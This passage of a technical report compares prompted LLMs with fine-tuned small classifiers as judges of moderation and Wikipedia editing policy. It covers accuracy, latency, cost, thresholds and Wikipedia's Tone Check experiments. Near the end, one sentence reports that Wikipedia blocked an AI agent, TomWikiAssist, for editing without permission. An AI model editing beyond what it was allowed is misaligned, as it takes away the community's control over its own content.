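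When prompted, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was right 90.5 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 was right 89.8 percent. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, PolicyGuard-4B, on the benchmark, and it scored 90.1 percent. A similar model without this training scored 69.0 percent. With rules this explicit, fine-tuning made a small model about as accurate as much larger ones that had no special training.

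An LLM produced most of the labels, and people who relabelled 287 pairs agreed with it on 89.8 percent of them. Half-point differences between the best models therefore don't show which one follows rules best.

PolicyGuard-4B also transferred well. When Wen and colleagues trained it on four kinds of website and tested it on a fifth, its accuracy averaged 90.8 percent, compared with 93.3 percent on the kinds it had trained on. The Reddit models transferred much less reliably, perhaps because each was trained with the rules of only one subreddit. Those rules were the same in every training example, so the model could ignore them, whereas PolicyGuard-4B trained on many different rules and had to use each one to answer correctly. But its test was also easier, because an LLM had drafted the rules for all five kinds of website in the same way.

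### Models that read the policy at run time

Some developers now train models to apply whatever policy a user supplies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is one such model, and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes another, built on a model with only 4 billion parameters. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for the same model without the extra training and 43.2 percent for GPT-5.

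An independent test, *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), was much less favourable. It gave models 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot and asked which rules of a policy each conversation broke. Each policy had three versions. The first was a list of independent rules. The second added exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that make it stricter. The third and hardest also had such exceptions and conditions, but was written in terms of invented concepts so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew about safety.

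The table shows how often a model identified exactly the right set of broken rules, first when it was given the whole policy and then when it judged one rule at a time.

| Policy | Rules, on average | gpt-oss-safeguard, whole policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard, rule by rule | GPT-5.5, rule by rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 38.6% | 54.0% | 46.5% | 47.8% |
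| With exceptions and conditions | 29 | 2.0% | 35.3% | 42.3% | 51.5% |
| In invented concepts | 33 | 0.2% | 12.9% | 8.0% | 12.1% |

These scores are lower than the accuracy on individual rules because a model must judge every rule in the set correctly. If it judges each of $K$ rules correctly with probability $a$, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole set right with probability $a^K$. GPT-5.5's scores of 54.0 percent on 16 rules and 35.3 percent on 29 rules then both correspond to an accuracy of about 96 percent per rule (for example, $0.96^{16} \approx 0.52$). The longer list alone could therefore explain why GPT-5.5 did worse once the policies had exceptions. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the same calculation gives a drop from 94 to 87 percent per rule, so the exceptions themselves seem to have made it less accurate.

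Judging one rule at a time removed most of that difficulty. But the benchmark came with the parts of the policy relevant to each rule already picked out. A developer with a real policy would have to find those parts first.

Zhang and colleagues found that models often reacted to a keyword without checking who had made the statement. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a view that the chatbot had attributed to someone else as the chatbot's own, much as GPT-4 did with attributed opinions on Wikipedia. More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 mainly with the harder policies. On a score that allows a few wrong rules, it gained 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and 14.5 on those that use invented concepts, but little on independent rules.

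The strongest case for giving a general-purpose LLM the written policy comes from the social network Bluesky. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with the platform's own moderation, using posts that the researchers had labelled under Bluesky's policy. On randomly chosen posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60, and Bluesky's system had 0.22. The published rates imply that only 24 of these posts were unsafe. Gemini found 16 of them and Bluesky's system found three, but Gemini also wrongly flagged 13 other posts, while Bluesky's system made no false flags. The sample is small, but the difference in recall is too large to attribute to chance. The study shows that an LLM can outperform a deployed system, but it didn't compare prompting with fine-tuning, because it didn't include a model fine-tuned on Bluesky's decisions.

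Detailed instructions helped LLMs judge Bluesky posts more than they had helped GPT-4 judge neutrality. When given only the names and short definitions of the violations, the LLMs flagged far too many posts. Adding rules on the scope and exceptions of each violation roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25 percent. Specialised safety models did worse than general-purpose ones. Shieldstral, a safety model trained to follow different policies, flagged 34 percent of the random posts and had an F1 of 0.13, compared with 0.35 for the general-purpose model it was built on.

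An LLM can also learn from past decisions without fine-tuning if its prompt includes them. When ten typical examples of each violation replaced the detailed policy, Gemini's F1 was 0.59, about the same as before. When Majumdar and colleagues instead chose the examples most similar to the post under review, the models flagged too much.

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, had more success with similar examples. They used Reddit and Facebook rules to test Jev and Laya, two models that return a choice or a probability instead of text. Adding the five most similar past decisions to the written rules made Jev 5 to 22 points more accurate at identifying which rule, if any, had been broken. For Laya, the examples often changed only how much content it flagged. Jev may have benefited because the similar cases could include content that moderators had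 allowed. In the Bluesky test, all the similar examples were violations, and the safe examples were a separate set of ten posts.

### Conditions that favour each approach

A few hundred labels can be enough for fine-tuning if they follow a consistent pattern. A fine-tuned RoBERTa beat every prompt on the hyperpartisan articles with only 645 training examples. More labels don't help much if the pattern is weak, as with the Portuguese neutrality classifier. Without labels, the options are to prompt an LLM or use a model already trained to apply written policies.

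Frequent rule changes favour prompting over fine-tuning. A subreddit that wanted to repeat the training in *SLM-Mod* after changing its rules would have to wait until its moderators had removed 4,000 comments under the new rules. But a prompted judge's decisions can change even when the rules stay the same. GPT-4o's recall on the Reddit comments fell from 55.7 percent in the May 2024 release to 44.7 percent in the August release, which missed 2,166 comments that the May release had correctly flagged. A developer can avoid this by running an open model and updating it only after testing.

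The more explicitly a rule describes a violation, the less a large LLM gains from past decisions. Before collecting labels, a developer could have two people apply the written rule to the same texts without seeing the moderators' decisions. If they often disagree, the written rule probably isn't enough for an LLM either, and the judge will need past decisions, through fine-tuning or in the prompt.

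Fine-tuning works best when new text resembles the training text. If a platform's content is varied or changes quickly, a prompted LLM is the safer choice, though it may still perform poorly, as it did on Bell's tweets. A change in the share of text that a model flags can give early warning of poor performance, and measuring it requires no new labels. For example, Bell's BERT flagged about half of the sentences from familiar sources but more than 99 percent of the tweets.

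## Counting cost and response time

A judge can be accurate enough but still too slow or too expensive to run. The citation model that Baigutanova and colleagues built for the Wikimedia Foundation had to handle about six edits a second and return a result within 500 milliseconds. It also had to run without GPUs, the chips that LLMs normally run on, because the Foundation has had difficulty adopting fully open-source ones. The service runs on four ordinary processor (CPU) cores with 6 GB of memory.

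### Seconds per sentence

The table shows the average time each model took to judge one sentence.

| Model | Hardware | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Four CPU cores | 0.091 |
| DistilBERT | Four CPU cores | 0.045 |
| DistilBERT, 8-bit (deployed) | Four CPU cores | 0.023 |
| DistilBERT, ONNX | Four CPU cores | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit | GPU | 0.110 |
| Llama 3 70B, 4-bit | GPU | 3.390 |
| Llama 3 70B, 16-bit | GPU | 5.268 |

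The LLMs ran on much more powerful hardware than the small models, though it's unclear exactly which hardware. Baigutanova and colleagues mention one additional GPU, an AMD Instinct MI210, but also write that they ran the LLMs through Together.AI, a company that hosts open models. The 16-bit Llama 3 70B takes up about 140 GB, and an MI210 has 64 GB of memory, so at least that model can't have fitted on one. If the times came from Together.AI, they include network delays and any slowdown from other jobs on its machines. The researchers also ran each LLM twice per sentence and don't state whether the times cover one run or both.

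Better hardware greatly reduces response time. On Nvidia's H100, a faster GPU, Wen and colleagues measured 0.085 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.305 seconds for Llama 3.3 70B. The 70B model was about 11 times faster than the quickest 70-billion-parameter model in the Wikimedia test, though the comparison is rough because the texts and prompts were different. It would have met the 500-millisecond limit for a single sentence. Wen and colleagues' fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model took 0.0225 seconds on the H100, about the same as the deployed DistilBERT on four CPU cores.

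### Quantization

Halving DistilBERT's time from 0.045 to 0.023 seconds took no new training. It came from quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. A parameter is normally a 32-bit number. To store a group of parameters $w$ as 8-bit integers, a program can choose a scale $s$ and round:

$$s = \frac{\max |w|}{127} \qquad q = \operatorname{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right)$$

If the largest parameter in the group is 0.5, the scale is about 0.0039. A parameter of 0.1234 becomes the integer 31, which stands for 0.1220. The processor runs faster because it has less data to move and can do most of its arithmetic on small integers, but the rounding makes the parameters slightly less accurate.

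The deployed version quantizes the parameters in advance and the intermediate results as it processes each sentence. Quantization lowers its AUC-ROC from 0.765 to 0.750. That loss is slightly larger than the 0.011 that the researchers would have gained by using the full-size BERT, which takes twice as long as the unquantized DistilBERT.

The researchers avoided this loss in another version, which they converted to a format called ONNX and optimized before quantizing. It took only 0.014 seconds and kept the AUC-ROC of 0.765. They didn't deploy it because the Foundation's servers were set up for PyTorch, a different software framework, and they left the change for later.

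### From seconds to servers

Suppose each edit triggers a new score for the whole article, and each article has 50 uncited sentences. At six edits a second, 300 sentences need scoring every second. If each server handles one sentence at a time, the deployed DistilBERT needs 300 × 0.023 = 6.9 servers, or 7 in practice. The table shows the same calculation for other models. Its middle column is for an arrangement, explained below, that needs fewer servers because only 18 sentences a second are rescored.

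| Model | Servers for 300 sentences a second | Servers for 18 | Time for one article |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, ONNX | 5 | 1 | 0.7 s |
| DistilBERT, 8-bit | 7 | 1 | 1.2 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 2 | 5.5 s |
| Llama 3 70B, 4-bit | about 1,000 | about 61 | 170 s |

For the LLMs, a "server" means a copy of whatever hardware produced the measured time, so 33 of them would cost far more than 33 of the small model's servers. The counts also assume that edits arrive evenly. Seven DistilBERT servers would be busy 99 percent of the time, so a burst of edits would create a queue that took a long time to clear. Ten would be busy 69 percent of the time.

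Adding servers shortens the wait for a single article only if the system divides the article's sentences among them. The deployed model can process 21 sentences in 500 milliseconds when it handles them one at a time. If the 500-millisecond limit applies to a whole article, the model exceeds it on any article with more than 21 uncited sentences. Baigutanova and colleagues acknowledge that long articles take longer and suggest processing sentences in chunks.

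Batching, or processing several sentences together, helps GPUs most. A GPU processing a single short text spends much of its time loading the model's parameters from memory, but it can use each load for a whole batch. An operator who batched well would need far fewer than 1,000 copies of the 70-billion-parameter model, though each sentence might have to wait briefly for its batch to fill.

The biggest saving comes from storing each sentence's score and calculating a new one only when the model's input changes, since most edits leave most of an article unchanged. For this model, the input includes the sentences on either side, so an edit to one sentence affects up to three scores. Six such edits a second require up to 18 new scores instead of 300. That would use 41 percent of one DistilBERT server's capacity. An edit that renames a section would still require new scores for all the uncited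 sentences in it.

### BERT against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared small masked models with LLMs on accuracy, time and price together. The four standard tasks were deciding whether a film review is positive, doing the same for single sentences about films, sorting news into four topics, and sorting encyclopedia-style descriptions into 14 categories. The small models ran on two virtual CPUs in Google's cloud, and the LLMs ran on their makers' servers, which customers pay to use through an API.

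The table shows BERT and the two LLMs without examples in the prompt. Ninety-five percent of requests took less time than the figure in the fourth column.

| Task and model | Macro F1 | Median time | 95th percentile | Cost per million texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: BERT | 93.4 | 0.48 s | 1.12 s | $25 |
| Film reviews: GPT-4o | 96.1 | 0.34 s | 0.55 s | $843 |
| Film reviews: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5 | 1.31 s | 1.87 s | $1,175 |
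| Film sentences: BERT | 94.4 | 0.15 s | 0.19 s | $8 |
| Film sentences: GPT-4o | 87.0 | 0.38 s | 0.59 s | $192 |
| Film sentences: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.8 | 1.39 s | 2.05 s | $327 |
| News topics: BERT | 94.4 | 0.20 s | 0.29 s | $10 |
| News topics: GPT-4o | 87.9 | 0.41 s | 0.69 s | $276 |
| News topics: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4 | 1.43 s | 2.30 s | $441 |
| Categories: BERT | 99.4 | 0.20 s | 0.36 s | $11 |
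| Categories: GPT-4o | 96.1 | 0.41 s | 0.61 s | $463 |
| Categories: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8 | 1.13 s | 1.68 s | $752 |

According to the abstract, small models are one to two orders of magnitude cheaper and faster. The results support this for price, with BERT 25 to 70 times cheaper, but mostly not for speed. BERT was only two to three times faster than GPT-4o on three tasks, and it was slower on the film reviews, which averaged more than 300 tokens. The largest speed gap in the study was 14-fold, between DistilBERT and Claude on film sentences.

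Slow responses matter more when a task involves many requests. If a system sends all 50 sentences of an article to an LLM at the same moment, it has to wait for the slowest reply. Assuming the delays are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds the 95th percentile is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

An editor would therefore usually wait longer than the times in the fourth column, and sometimes much longer. On news topics, one Claude request in a hundred took over 4.5 seconds.

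These tasks are simpler than policy judgments. Most readers agree on whether a film review is positive, and the small models had between 25,000 and 560,000 training examples. The F1 scores are therefore weak evidence of how the two kinds of model would compare on neutrality or verifiability. The response times apply better to those judgments, because they depend mainly on the hardware and the length of the text.

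### Current prices

The study's LLM costs, based on January 2026 prices, are already out of date. GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. In July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, then its cheapest current model, by about 80 percent, to $0.20 and $1.20 (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, came out in September at $0.10 and $0.50 (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026).

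At GPT-6 Luna's price, GPT-4o's prompts for the film sentences would cost $7.80 per million, compared with $7.79 for BERT. On the other tasks, the LLM would cost between 7 and 73 percent more than BERT, instead of 26 to 43 times as much. These estimates assume that GPT-6 Luna divides text into the same number of tokens as GPT-4o and answers without reasoning first. Valdes Gonzalez expected the conclusions to hold after moderate price cuts, but a 25-fold cut in the input price has removed most of BERT's cost advantage over the cheapest LLMs. The study didn't test GPT-6 Luna's accuracy on these tasks.

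Developers get these savings only by switching models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, which took effect at the end of August. Developers also have to retest the judge after each switch.

A policy judgment needs a longer prompt than a film sentence does. Suppose the prompt contains 250 tokens of rules and 150 tokens of text and context, and the answer takes 5 tokens. A million judgments by GPT-6 Luna would then cost

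$$400 \times \$0.10 + 5 \times \$0.50 = \$42.50$$

The next table adds a mid-priced model and two of the most capable ones. Their prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026). The last column assumes that the model writes 300 tokens of reasoning before its answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Million judgments, answer only | Million judgments, with reasoning |
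|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $42.50 | $192.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $850 | $3,850 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $3,400 | $15,400 |

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 has the same list prices as GPT-6 Luna for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, but users can't reduce the cost by turning off its reasoning, as Willison (2026) points out in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*. He also found that the model splits the same text into about 1.25 times as many tokens as the previous Haiku did.

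Reasoning also increases response time. Willison had Haiku 5.5, at its lowest reasoning setting, write code to draw a pelican on a bicycle, which took 7 seconds and cost 0.0936 cents. At $0.50 per million tokens, that cost corresponds to about 1,870 tokens, or 270 a second. At that speed, 300 tokens of reasoning would take roughly 1.1 seconds, more than twice the Foundation's limit.

Batch processing and caching can both lower the cost. Anthropic halves the price for batch processing, in which the customer accepts a delay. That suits a weekly check of old articles but not a warning that appears while someone is writing. Providers also charge less for recently processed text that they have cached, such as the rules at the start of every prompt. OpenAI charges a tenth of the usual input price for cached text. The full neutrality policy is roughly 20,000 tokens long. Including it in a million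 prompts to GPT-6 Luna would cost $2,000 without caching and about $200 with it. For Claude Fable 5.2, the figures are $160,000 and $4,000.

A developer could also put all 50 sentences of an article into one prompt and pay for the rules only once. With 30 tokens per sentence and 5 per answer, the cost of using GPT-6 Luna would fall to about a seventh. But judging many sentences at once may make the LLM less accurate, so the developer would need to test this setup separately.

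### When training pays for itself

The price of a small model in these comparisons covers only the computing time to run it. Valdes Gonzalez left out the cost of training, where people's time costs much more than computing. The computing is cheap because one pass through the training data took only between 1 minute 40 seconds and 53 minutes on an Nvidia A100 GPU.

Suppose a platform has no past decisions to learn from and needs 5,000 labelled sentences. If two people label each sentence, taking 30 seconds apiece at $24 an hour, the labels cost $2,000. Two weeks of an engineer's time to train and deploy the model, at $75 an hour, adds $6,000. Retraining it once a quarter takes the engineer a day, which averages $200 a month. The comparison leaves out the cost of a labelled test set because both kinds of judge need one.

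The small model also needs a server that is always ready. At the cloud prices in Valdes Gonzalez's study, four CPUs with 6 GB of memory cost $288 a month, whether or not any text arrives. Let $F$ be the initial cost, $S$ the monthly cost of the server and retraining, and $c$ the LLM's price per million judgments. The two options cost the same over the first year if the monthly volume, in millions of sentences, is

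$$V = \frac{F/12 + S}{c} = \frac{667 + 488}{c}$$

| LLM | Break-even volume per month, answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27 million | 6 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.4 million | 300,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | 340,000 | 75,000 |

A site that checks a million sentences a month would pay $42.50 for GPT-6 Luna, so it has no financial reason to train a model if GPT-6 Luna is accurate enough. Wikipedia is well above the break-even volume. Scoring only the affected sentences would mean checking 47 million a month, at a monthly cost of about $2,000 with GPT-6 Luna or $1,150 with the small model in its first year. Rescoring whole articles would mean checking 778 million sentences a month, at a monthly cost of $33,000 with GPT-6 Luna or about $2,900 with ten small-model servers.

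These break-even volumes are sensitive to the assumptions. Footnotes supply free citation labels, which lowers the volume, but the price of the cheapest LLMs affects it much more. Before July's price cut, GPT-5.6 Luna cost about $1 per million input tokens, ten times GPT-6 Luna's price, so in June training would have broken even at about a tenth of today's volume.

Extra policies raise the cost of both options. Five policies require five small models, each with its own labels, engineering and retraining, although the models could share a server. An LLM can check all five policies in one prompt, but the prompt grows to 1,400 tokens. The break-even volume with GPT-6 Luna is then about 30 million sentences a month, barely higher than for one policy, but it rises to about 115 million if the provider caches the rules. A model trained to read policies, such as the one Wen and colleagues built,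 avoids separate training for each policy but needs a GPU to run quickly.

For many platforms, reviewing false flags will cost more than running either kind of model. If a reviewer paid $24 an hour takes a minute to dismiss a false flag, each one costs 40 cents. Wrongly flagging one more sentence in every hundred then adds $4,000 per million sentences, more than the $3,400 it would cost to judge them all with Claude Fable 5.2 without reasoning. Wikipedia's reviewers are volunteers, so the Foundation wouldn't pay for this time, but it is still limited.

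## Setting thresholds and deciding who acts on a flag

The number of false flags people have to dismiss depends on how rare violations are, which a balanced test doesn't show. Suppose 5 percent of 10,000 edits are biased. The table applies rates from the neutrality tests to those edits, using the results of Claude Sonnet 4.5's best run and of the Wikimedia Foundation's BERT model on peacock language.

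| Judge | Recall | False alarms | Biased edits caught (of 500) | Sound edits flagged (of 9,500) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.2% | 30.2% | 341 | about 2,860 | 11% | 70% |
| BERT | 40% | 15.6% | 200 | about 1,480 | 12% | 82% |
| No flags at all | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | – | 95% |

On the balanced sets, about 70 percent of each model's flags were right. In the table, where violations are rare, only one flag in eight or nine is right. A judge that never flags anything has the best accuracy there, so accuracy is a poor guide when violations are rare. The table doesn't show which model is better, because Sonnet judged single sentences for any biased wording, while BERT judged whole articles for one kind.

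With $b$ as the base rate, the balance of right and wrong flags is

$$\frac{\text{right flags}}{\text{wrong flags}} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

At a base rate of 5 percent, the first factor is 1/19. The second factor is 2.3 for Sonnet and 2.6 for BERT, but it would have to be about 44 for 70 percent of flags to be correct. A judge that caught 40 percent of the biased edits would therefore have to wrongly flag fewer than 1 percent of the sound ones.

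A platform can also raise the base rate by using the judge only where violations are common. With either model's rates, about 30 percent of the edits would have to be biased for half of the flags to be right. Newcomers' edits are an obvious place to start. According to Wikipedia's page *Edit check/Tone Check*, 56 percent of the edits in which newer volunteers added content to English Wikipedia contained a peacock word, and editors reverted 22 percent of those. Editors revert for many reasons, so 22 percent isn't the base rate. But a plain word list would make a poor judge, since it would flag more than half of these edits, and editors left most of the flagged ones in place.

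### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold loses some correct flags but avoids a larger number of false ones. If the invented judge from the first section checked these 10,000 edits, raising its threshold from 0.50 to 0.75 would reduce correct flags from 400 to 250 and false flags from 3,800 to 950. Precision would rise from 10 to 21 percent.

A trained classifier makes this easy because it gives every edit a score. A developer can score a labelled sample once, sort it, and see the effect of every possible threshold. Ahamed and colleagues asked their LLMs for a single word, "biased" or "neutral", so there are no scores to sort, and the developer can only reword the prompt and run the test again. Their results for Sonnet 4.5, converted in the table to the same 10,000 edits, show that this gives little control.

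| Prompt | Biased edits caught | Sound edits flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 37 | 334 | 10% |
| Policy | 296 | 2,244 | 12% |
| Policy explained | 341 | 2,864 | 11% |

Sonnet flagged about a ninth as many edits without the policy as with the policy explained, but its flags were no more likely to be right. The first row is based on only seven false flags, so its true precision could be anywhere from about 5 to 22 percent. Even so, a stricter prompt is evidently not the same as a higher threshold.

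A developer can get a score from an LLM by using its log probabilities, as Baigutanova and colleagues did, if the provider reveals them. Otherwise, the developer can ask the LLM the same question several times and count how often it gives each answer, which multiplies the cost.

A score of 0.8 can also correspond to much less than an 80 percent chance that a flag is right. If a model was trained on equal numbers of biased and neutral passages and its scores are accurate for that mix, 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a passage is biased. If only 5 percent of the edits it checks are biased, those odds fall by a factor of 19, to 4 to 19, which is about a 17 percent chance. Developers therefore have to set the threshold using labeled examples from the setting where they will use the judge.

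### What a flag may trigger

The right threshold depends on what happens next. Let $B$ be the benefit of acting on a correct flag, $C$ the cost of acting on a wrong one, and $p$ the chance that the flag is right. Acting is worthwhile if $pB > (1-p)C$, which means

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

Suppose a flag only prompts the author to reread a sentence. If a false flag wastes 10 seconds of the author's time and a correct one saves a reviewer two minutes, flagging is worthwhile when the flag has at least an 8 percent chance of being right. If a flag instead triggers an automatic revert, and wrongly reverting a newcomer does 19 times as much harm as removing a biased sentence does good, that chance must be at least 95 percent. A judge's precision of 11 or 12 percent might be enough for prompting authors but is far too low for reverting edits automatically.

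The first calculation is too favorable to prompts, though, because it counts only the 10 seconds each one takes and ignores any harm from people giving up on their edits. Only an experiment with real authors can measure that harm.

### Tone Check

Tone Check is the Wikimedia Foundation's attempt to use a model in this modest role. A fine-tuned BERT model looks for promotional, derogatory or otherwise subjective wording in text that someone is adding to Wikipedia, and the editing software then asks the author to reconsider it. The Wikimedia Foundation's source code for the feature shows how it works:

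1. The editing software sends the model the new text, the article's title and the language.
2. If the model's verdict is "biased" with a score of at least 0.8, a card appears beside the passage.
3. The author can revise the text or decline. Anyone who declines can choose a reason: the wording is appropriate, the author is uncertain, or something else.
4. After a revision, the author can have the model check the text again. If no answer arrives within three seconds, the software drops the matter.

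According to the Wikimedia Foundation's design notes, authors who ignore the card see it again before saving, but they can still decline and publish. The software skips quoted text by default, which avoids some false flags on other people's opinions. Skipping quotes wouldn't prevent a false flag on a paraphrase, such as the sentence reporting that an advertisement called Obama a hypocrite. After volunteers tried to make the feature fail, the Foundation changed the card to make its uncertainty clearer.

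Each language edition can set its own threshold. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Document Tone Check model confidence threshold configurability on mediawiki.org*, testing suggests that the default of 0.8 matches volunteers' verdicts 95 percent of the time. This is an excellent result if volunteers agreed with 95 percent of the flags, but if the figure covers all verdicts, including those on unflagged text, never flagging anything could do just as well.

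For the first round of checking, the Wikimedia Foundation wanted at least three volunteers per language, and ideally five or more, to judge edits from the previous 12 months. The Foundation's *Invite volunteers to review Peacock language model (v1)* records that enough judgments were collected in English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese. The source code allows Tone Check in those five languages, although the model supports 17. The Foundation wants about 1,000 labelled samples for each further language, because the model has to match each edition's rules on biased language as well as understand the text. Editions with detailed policies and well-organized examples will therefore be easier to add. For the others, Wikimedia Research's *Research Report N° 13* (2025) mentions a new method for testing the model where labels are scarce.

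### The Tone Check experiment

In September 2025, the Foundation began a randomized experiment on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias. Half of the users on each, registered or not, could receive Tone Check's prompts. For the other half, the software only recorded when it would have shown a prompt, so the researchers could compare those cases with the ones where a prompt appeared.

The main measures were the share of new-content edits without biased language, the share that other editors didn't revert within 48 hours, and the share of started edits that authors published. The second measure is the most convincing because it depends on other people's decisions. If the same BERT model judged whether the published text was biased, an author who changed just enough words to clear the prompt would count as a success on the first measure.

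The Wikimedia Foundation's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* sets out in advance what the team would do about each result:

| Result | Planned response |
|---|---|
| Authors complete at least 20 percent fewer of the edits with a prompt | Pause expansion; limit the number of prompts or change the design |
| Reverts or blocks of users increase | Pause expansion; look for patterns of abuse |
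| More edits have neutral wording and survive | Expand |
| More edits have neutral wording, but reverts increase too | Pause expansion; examine the model and the reverted edits |
| Wording doesn't improve, but nothing gets worse | Pause expansion; find out why |

Writing this down beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result. But only the first row has a number. The others don't specify how large a change has to be, so a small difference due to chance could change the decision.

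The Wikimedia Foundation's *Report on Tone Check leading indicators* covers the first two weeks of the test. Prompts appeared in 9 percent of the new-content edits that the test group published (125 of 1,377). Authors completed 66.7 percent of edits with a prompt, compared with 68.3 percent of equivalent edits in the control group. Editors reverted edits with a prompt 5.3 percent less often than their equivalents on desktop and 19 percent less often on mobile. Fewer than 1 percent of the users who published an edit with a prompt were later blocked.

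These signs are encouraging but weak evidence, because 125 edits are far too few to measure a change in reverts. Suppose editors would revert 16 percent of such edits without Tone Check and 13 percent with it. The researchers would need about 2,200 edits in each group to detect that difference four times out of five. Collecting that many at the September rate would take about eight months, but the plan allowed about three before the final analysis.

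The report also mentions that edits in which the author revised the wording had a revert rate almost half that of the control group. This comparison is biased because people who accept advice about tone are probably more careful in other ways, so editors might have reverted fewer of their edits anyway.

Authors declined at least one prompt in 57 percent of the published edits that received prompts. Someone promoting an employer may decline a correct prompt, so this figure doesn't measure how often the prompts were wrong. Authors declined more often on desktop (63.8 percent) than on mobile (39 percent).

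The team considered lowering the threshold so that prompts would appear in more edits, but decided against it because changing it mid-experiment would have made the results hard to interpret.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Define and announce plan to deploy Tone Check as a default-on* describes the next step, scheduled for late March 2026, of turning the feature on for all newcomers and less experienced editors in the three editions. The plan's rules called for expansion if the wording improved and the better wording survived. By May, the Foundation had marked the work in these editions as finished, but the task of turning the feature on in every edition remained open.

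The same model also powers Revise Tone, which points newcomers to passages in existing articles that may need a more neutral tone. In an experiment on the Arabic, English, French and Portuguese Wikipedias, newcomers completed 38.7 percent more of these tasks than of the usual copyediting tasks, with no drop in the quality of their edits. Everyone in those editions has had access since July 2026, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Revise Tone Structured Task*. The result shows that newcomers will act on the flags, but not how many of the flags were right. A false flag is also a bigger problem here than in Tone Check, because newcomers are revising somebody else's sentence rather than their own new text. They may not know what the sentence was meant to convey, and may change a sound passage.

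### Reference Check

Reference Check, which uses no model, has produced the strongest experimental result for a prompt of this kind. Its 2024 version appeared when someone tried to save an edit that added more than 50 characters without a reference. Tone Check was the first feature in the series to use machine learning.

Neisler (2024), in *Reference Check AB Test Analysis*, reported on a randomized experiment in 11 language editions that included unregistered users and people with 100 or fewer edits.

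| Group | Published new-content edits | With a new reference and not reverted within 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10,875 | 2,061 (19.0%) |
| Reference Check | 10,072 | 4,275 (42.4%) |

The share rose by a factor of 2.2, mostly because people added references they would otherwise have left out. The number of surviving edits with a reference doubled, from 2,061 to 4,275, between randomly assigned groups of about equal size. Part of the rise in the share could also have come from people who gave up when the prompt appeared, since their unreferenced edits would drop out of the count.

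The prompt reduced edit completion by 10 percent overall and by 24 percent on mobile. The share of edits that added a reference but were still reverted rose by 5 percentage points, so some of the new references were probably poor or came with other problems.

A second experiment, on English Wikipedia in late 2025, had a smaller effect. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Run a controlled experiment to evaluate impact of Reference Check at en.wiki* reports a rise from 56.3 to 68.3 percent on the measure closest to the earlier one. A 2.2-fold rise was impossible from that starting point, since it would exceed 100 percent. On mobile, the share rose from 22.0 to 47.8 percent. Reverts also fell among edits with a prompt, though in the most cautious analysis the drop could have been due to chance.

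Reference Check works well with such a crude rule partly because the rule is nearly always right that the new text has no reference. The rule doesn't assess whether the text needs one, but only 6.6 percent of contributors in the 2024 experiment declined to add a reference, saying the text didn't need it. A citation-needed model could spare some of those people an unnecessary prompt, but it would also miss some sentences that need a source. Tone Check's task is harder because an author can reasonably dispute whether a sentence is promotional.

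### When an LLM decides alone

Grokipedia is probably the clearest example of an encyclopedia that lets an LLM decide alone. It began taking readers' suggestions in late 2025, and Grok decided which to accept. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often those decisions are right.

By contrast, AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026) reported in June that Jimmy Wales had ruled out AI editing of Wikipedia articles. Wales did see a use for AI agents in alerting editors to niche news they might otherwise miss, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026). Wikipedia had by then blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist for editing without permission. InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) describes a guideline that the Ukrainian edition adopted in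 May, much like the English one from March. The Ukrainian guideline bans using LLMs to write or rewrite articles but permits using them for supporting tasks such as finding sources, and it makes the person who publishes an edit responsible for it.

These rules are about who writes the text, so they allow an LLM that only flags passages, provided that a person decides what to do about them. The test results suggest that this is the right division of work.

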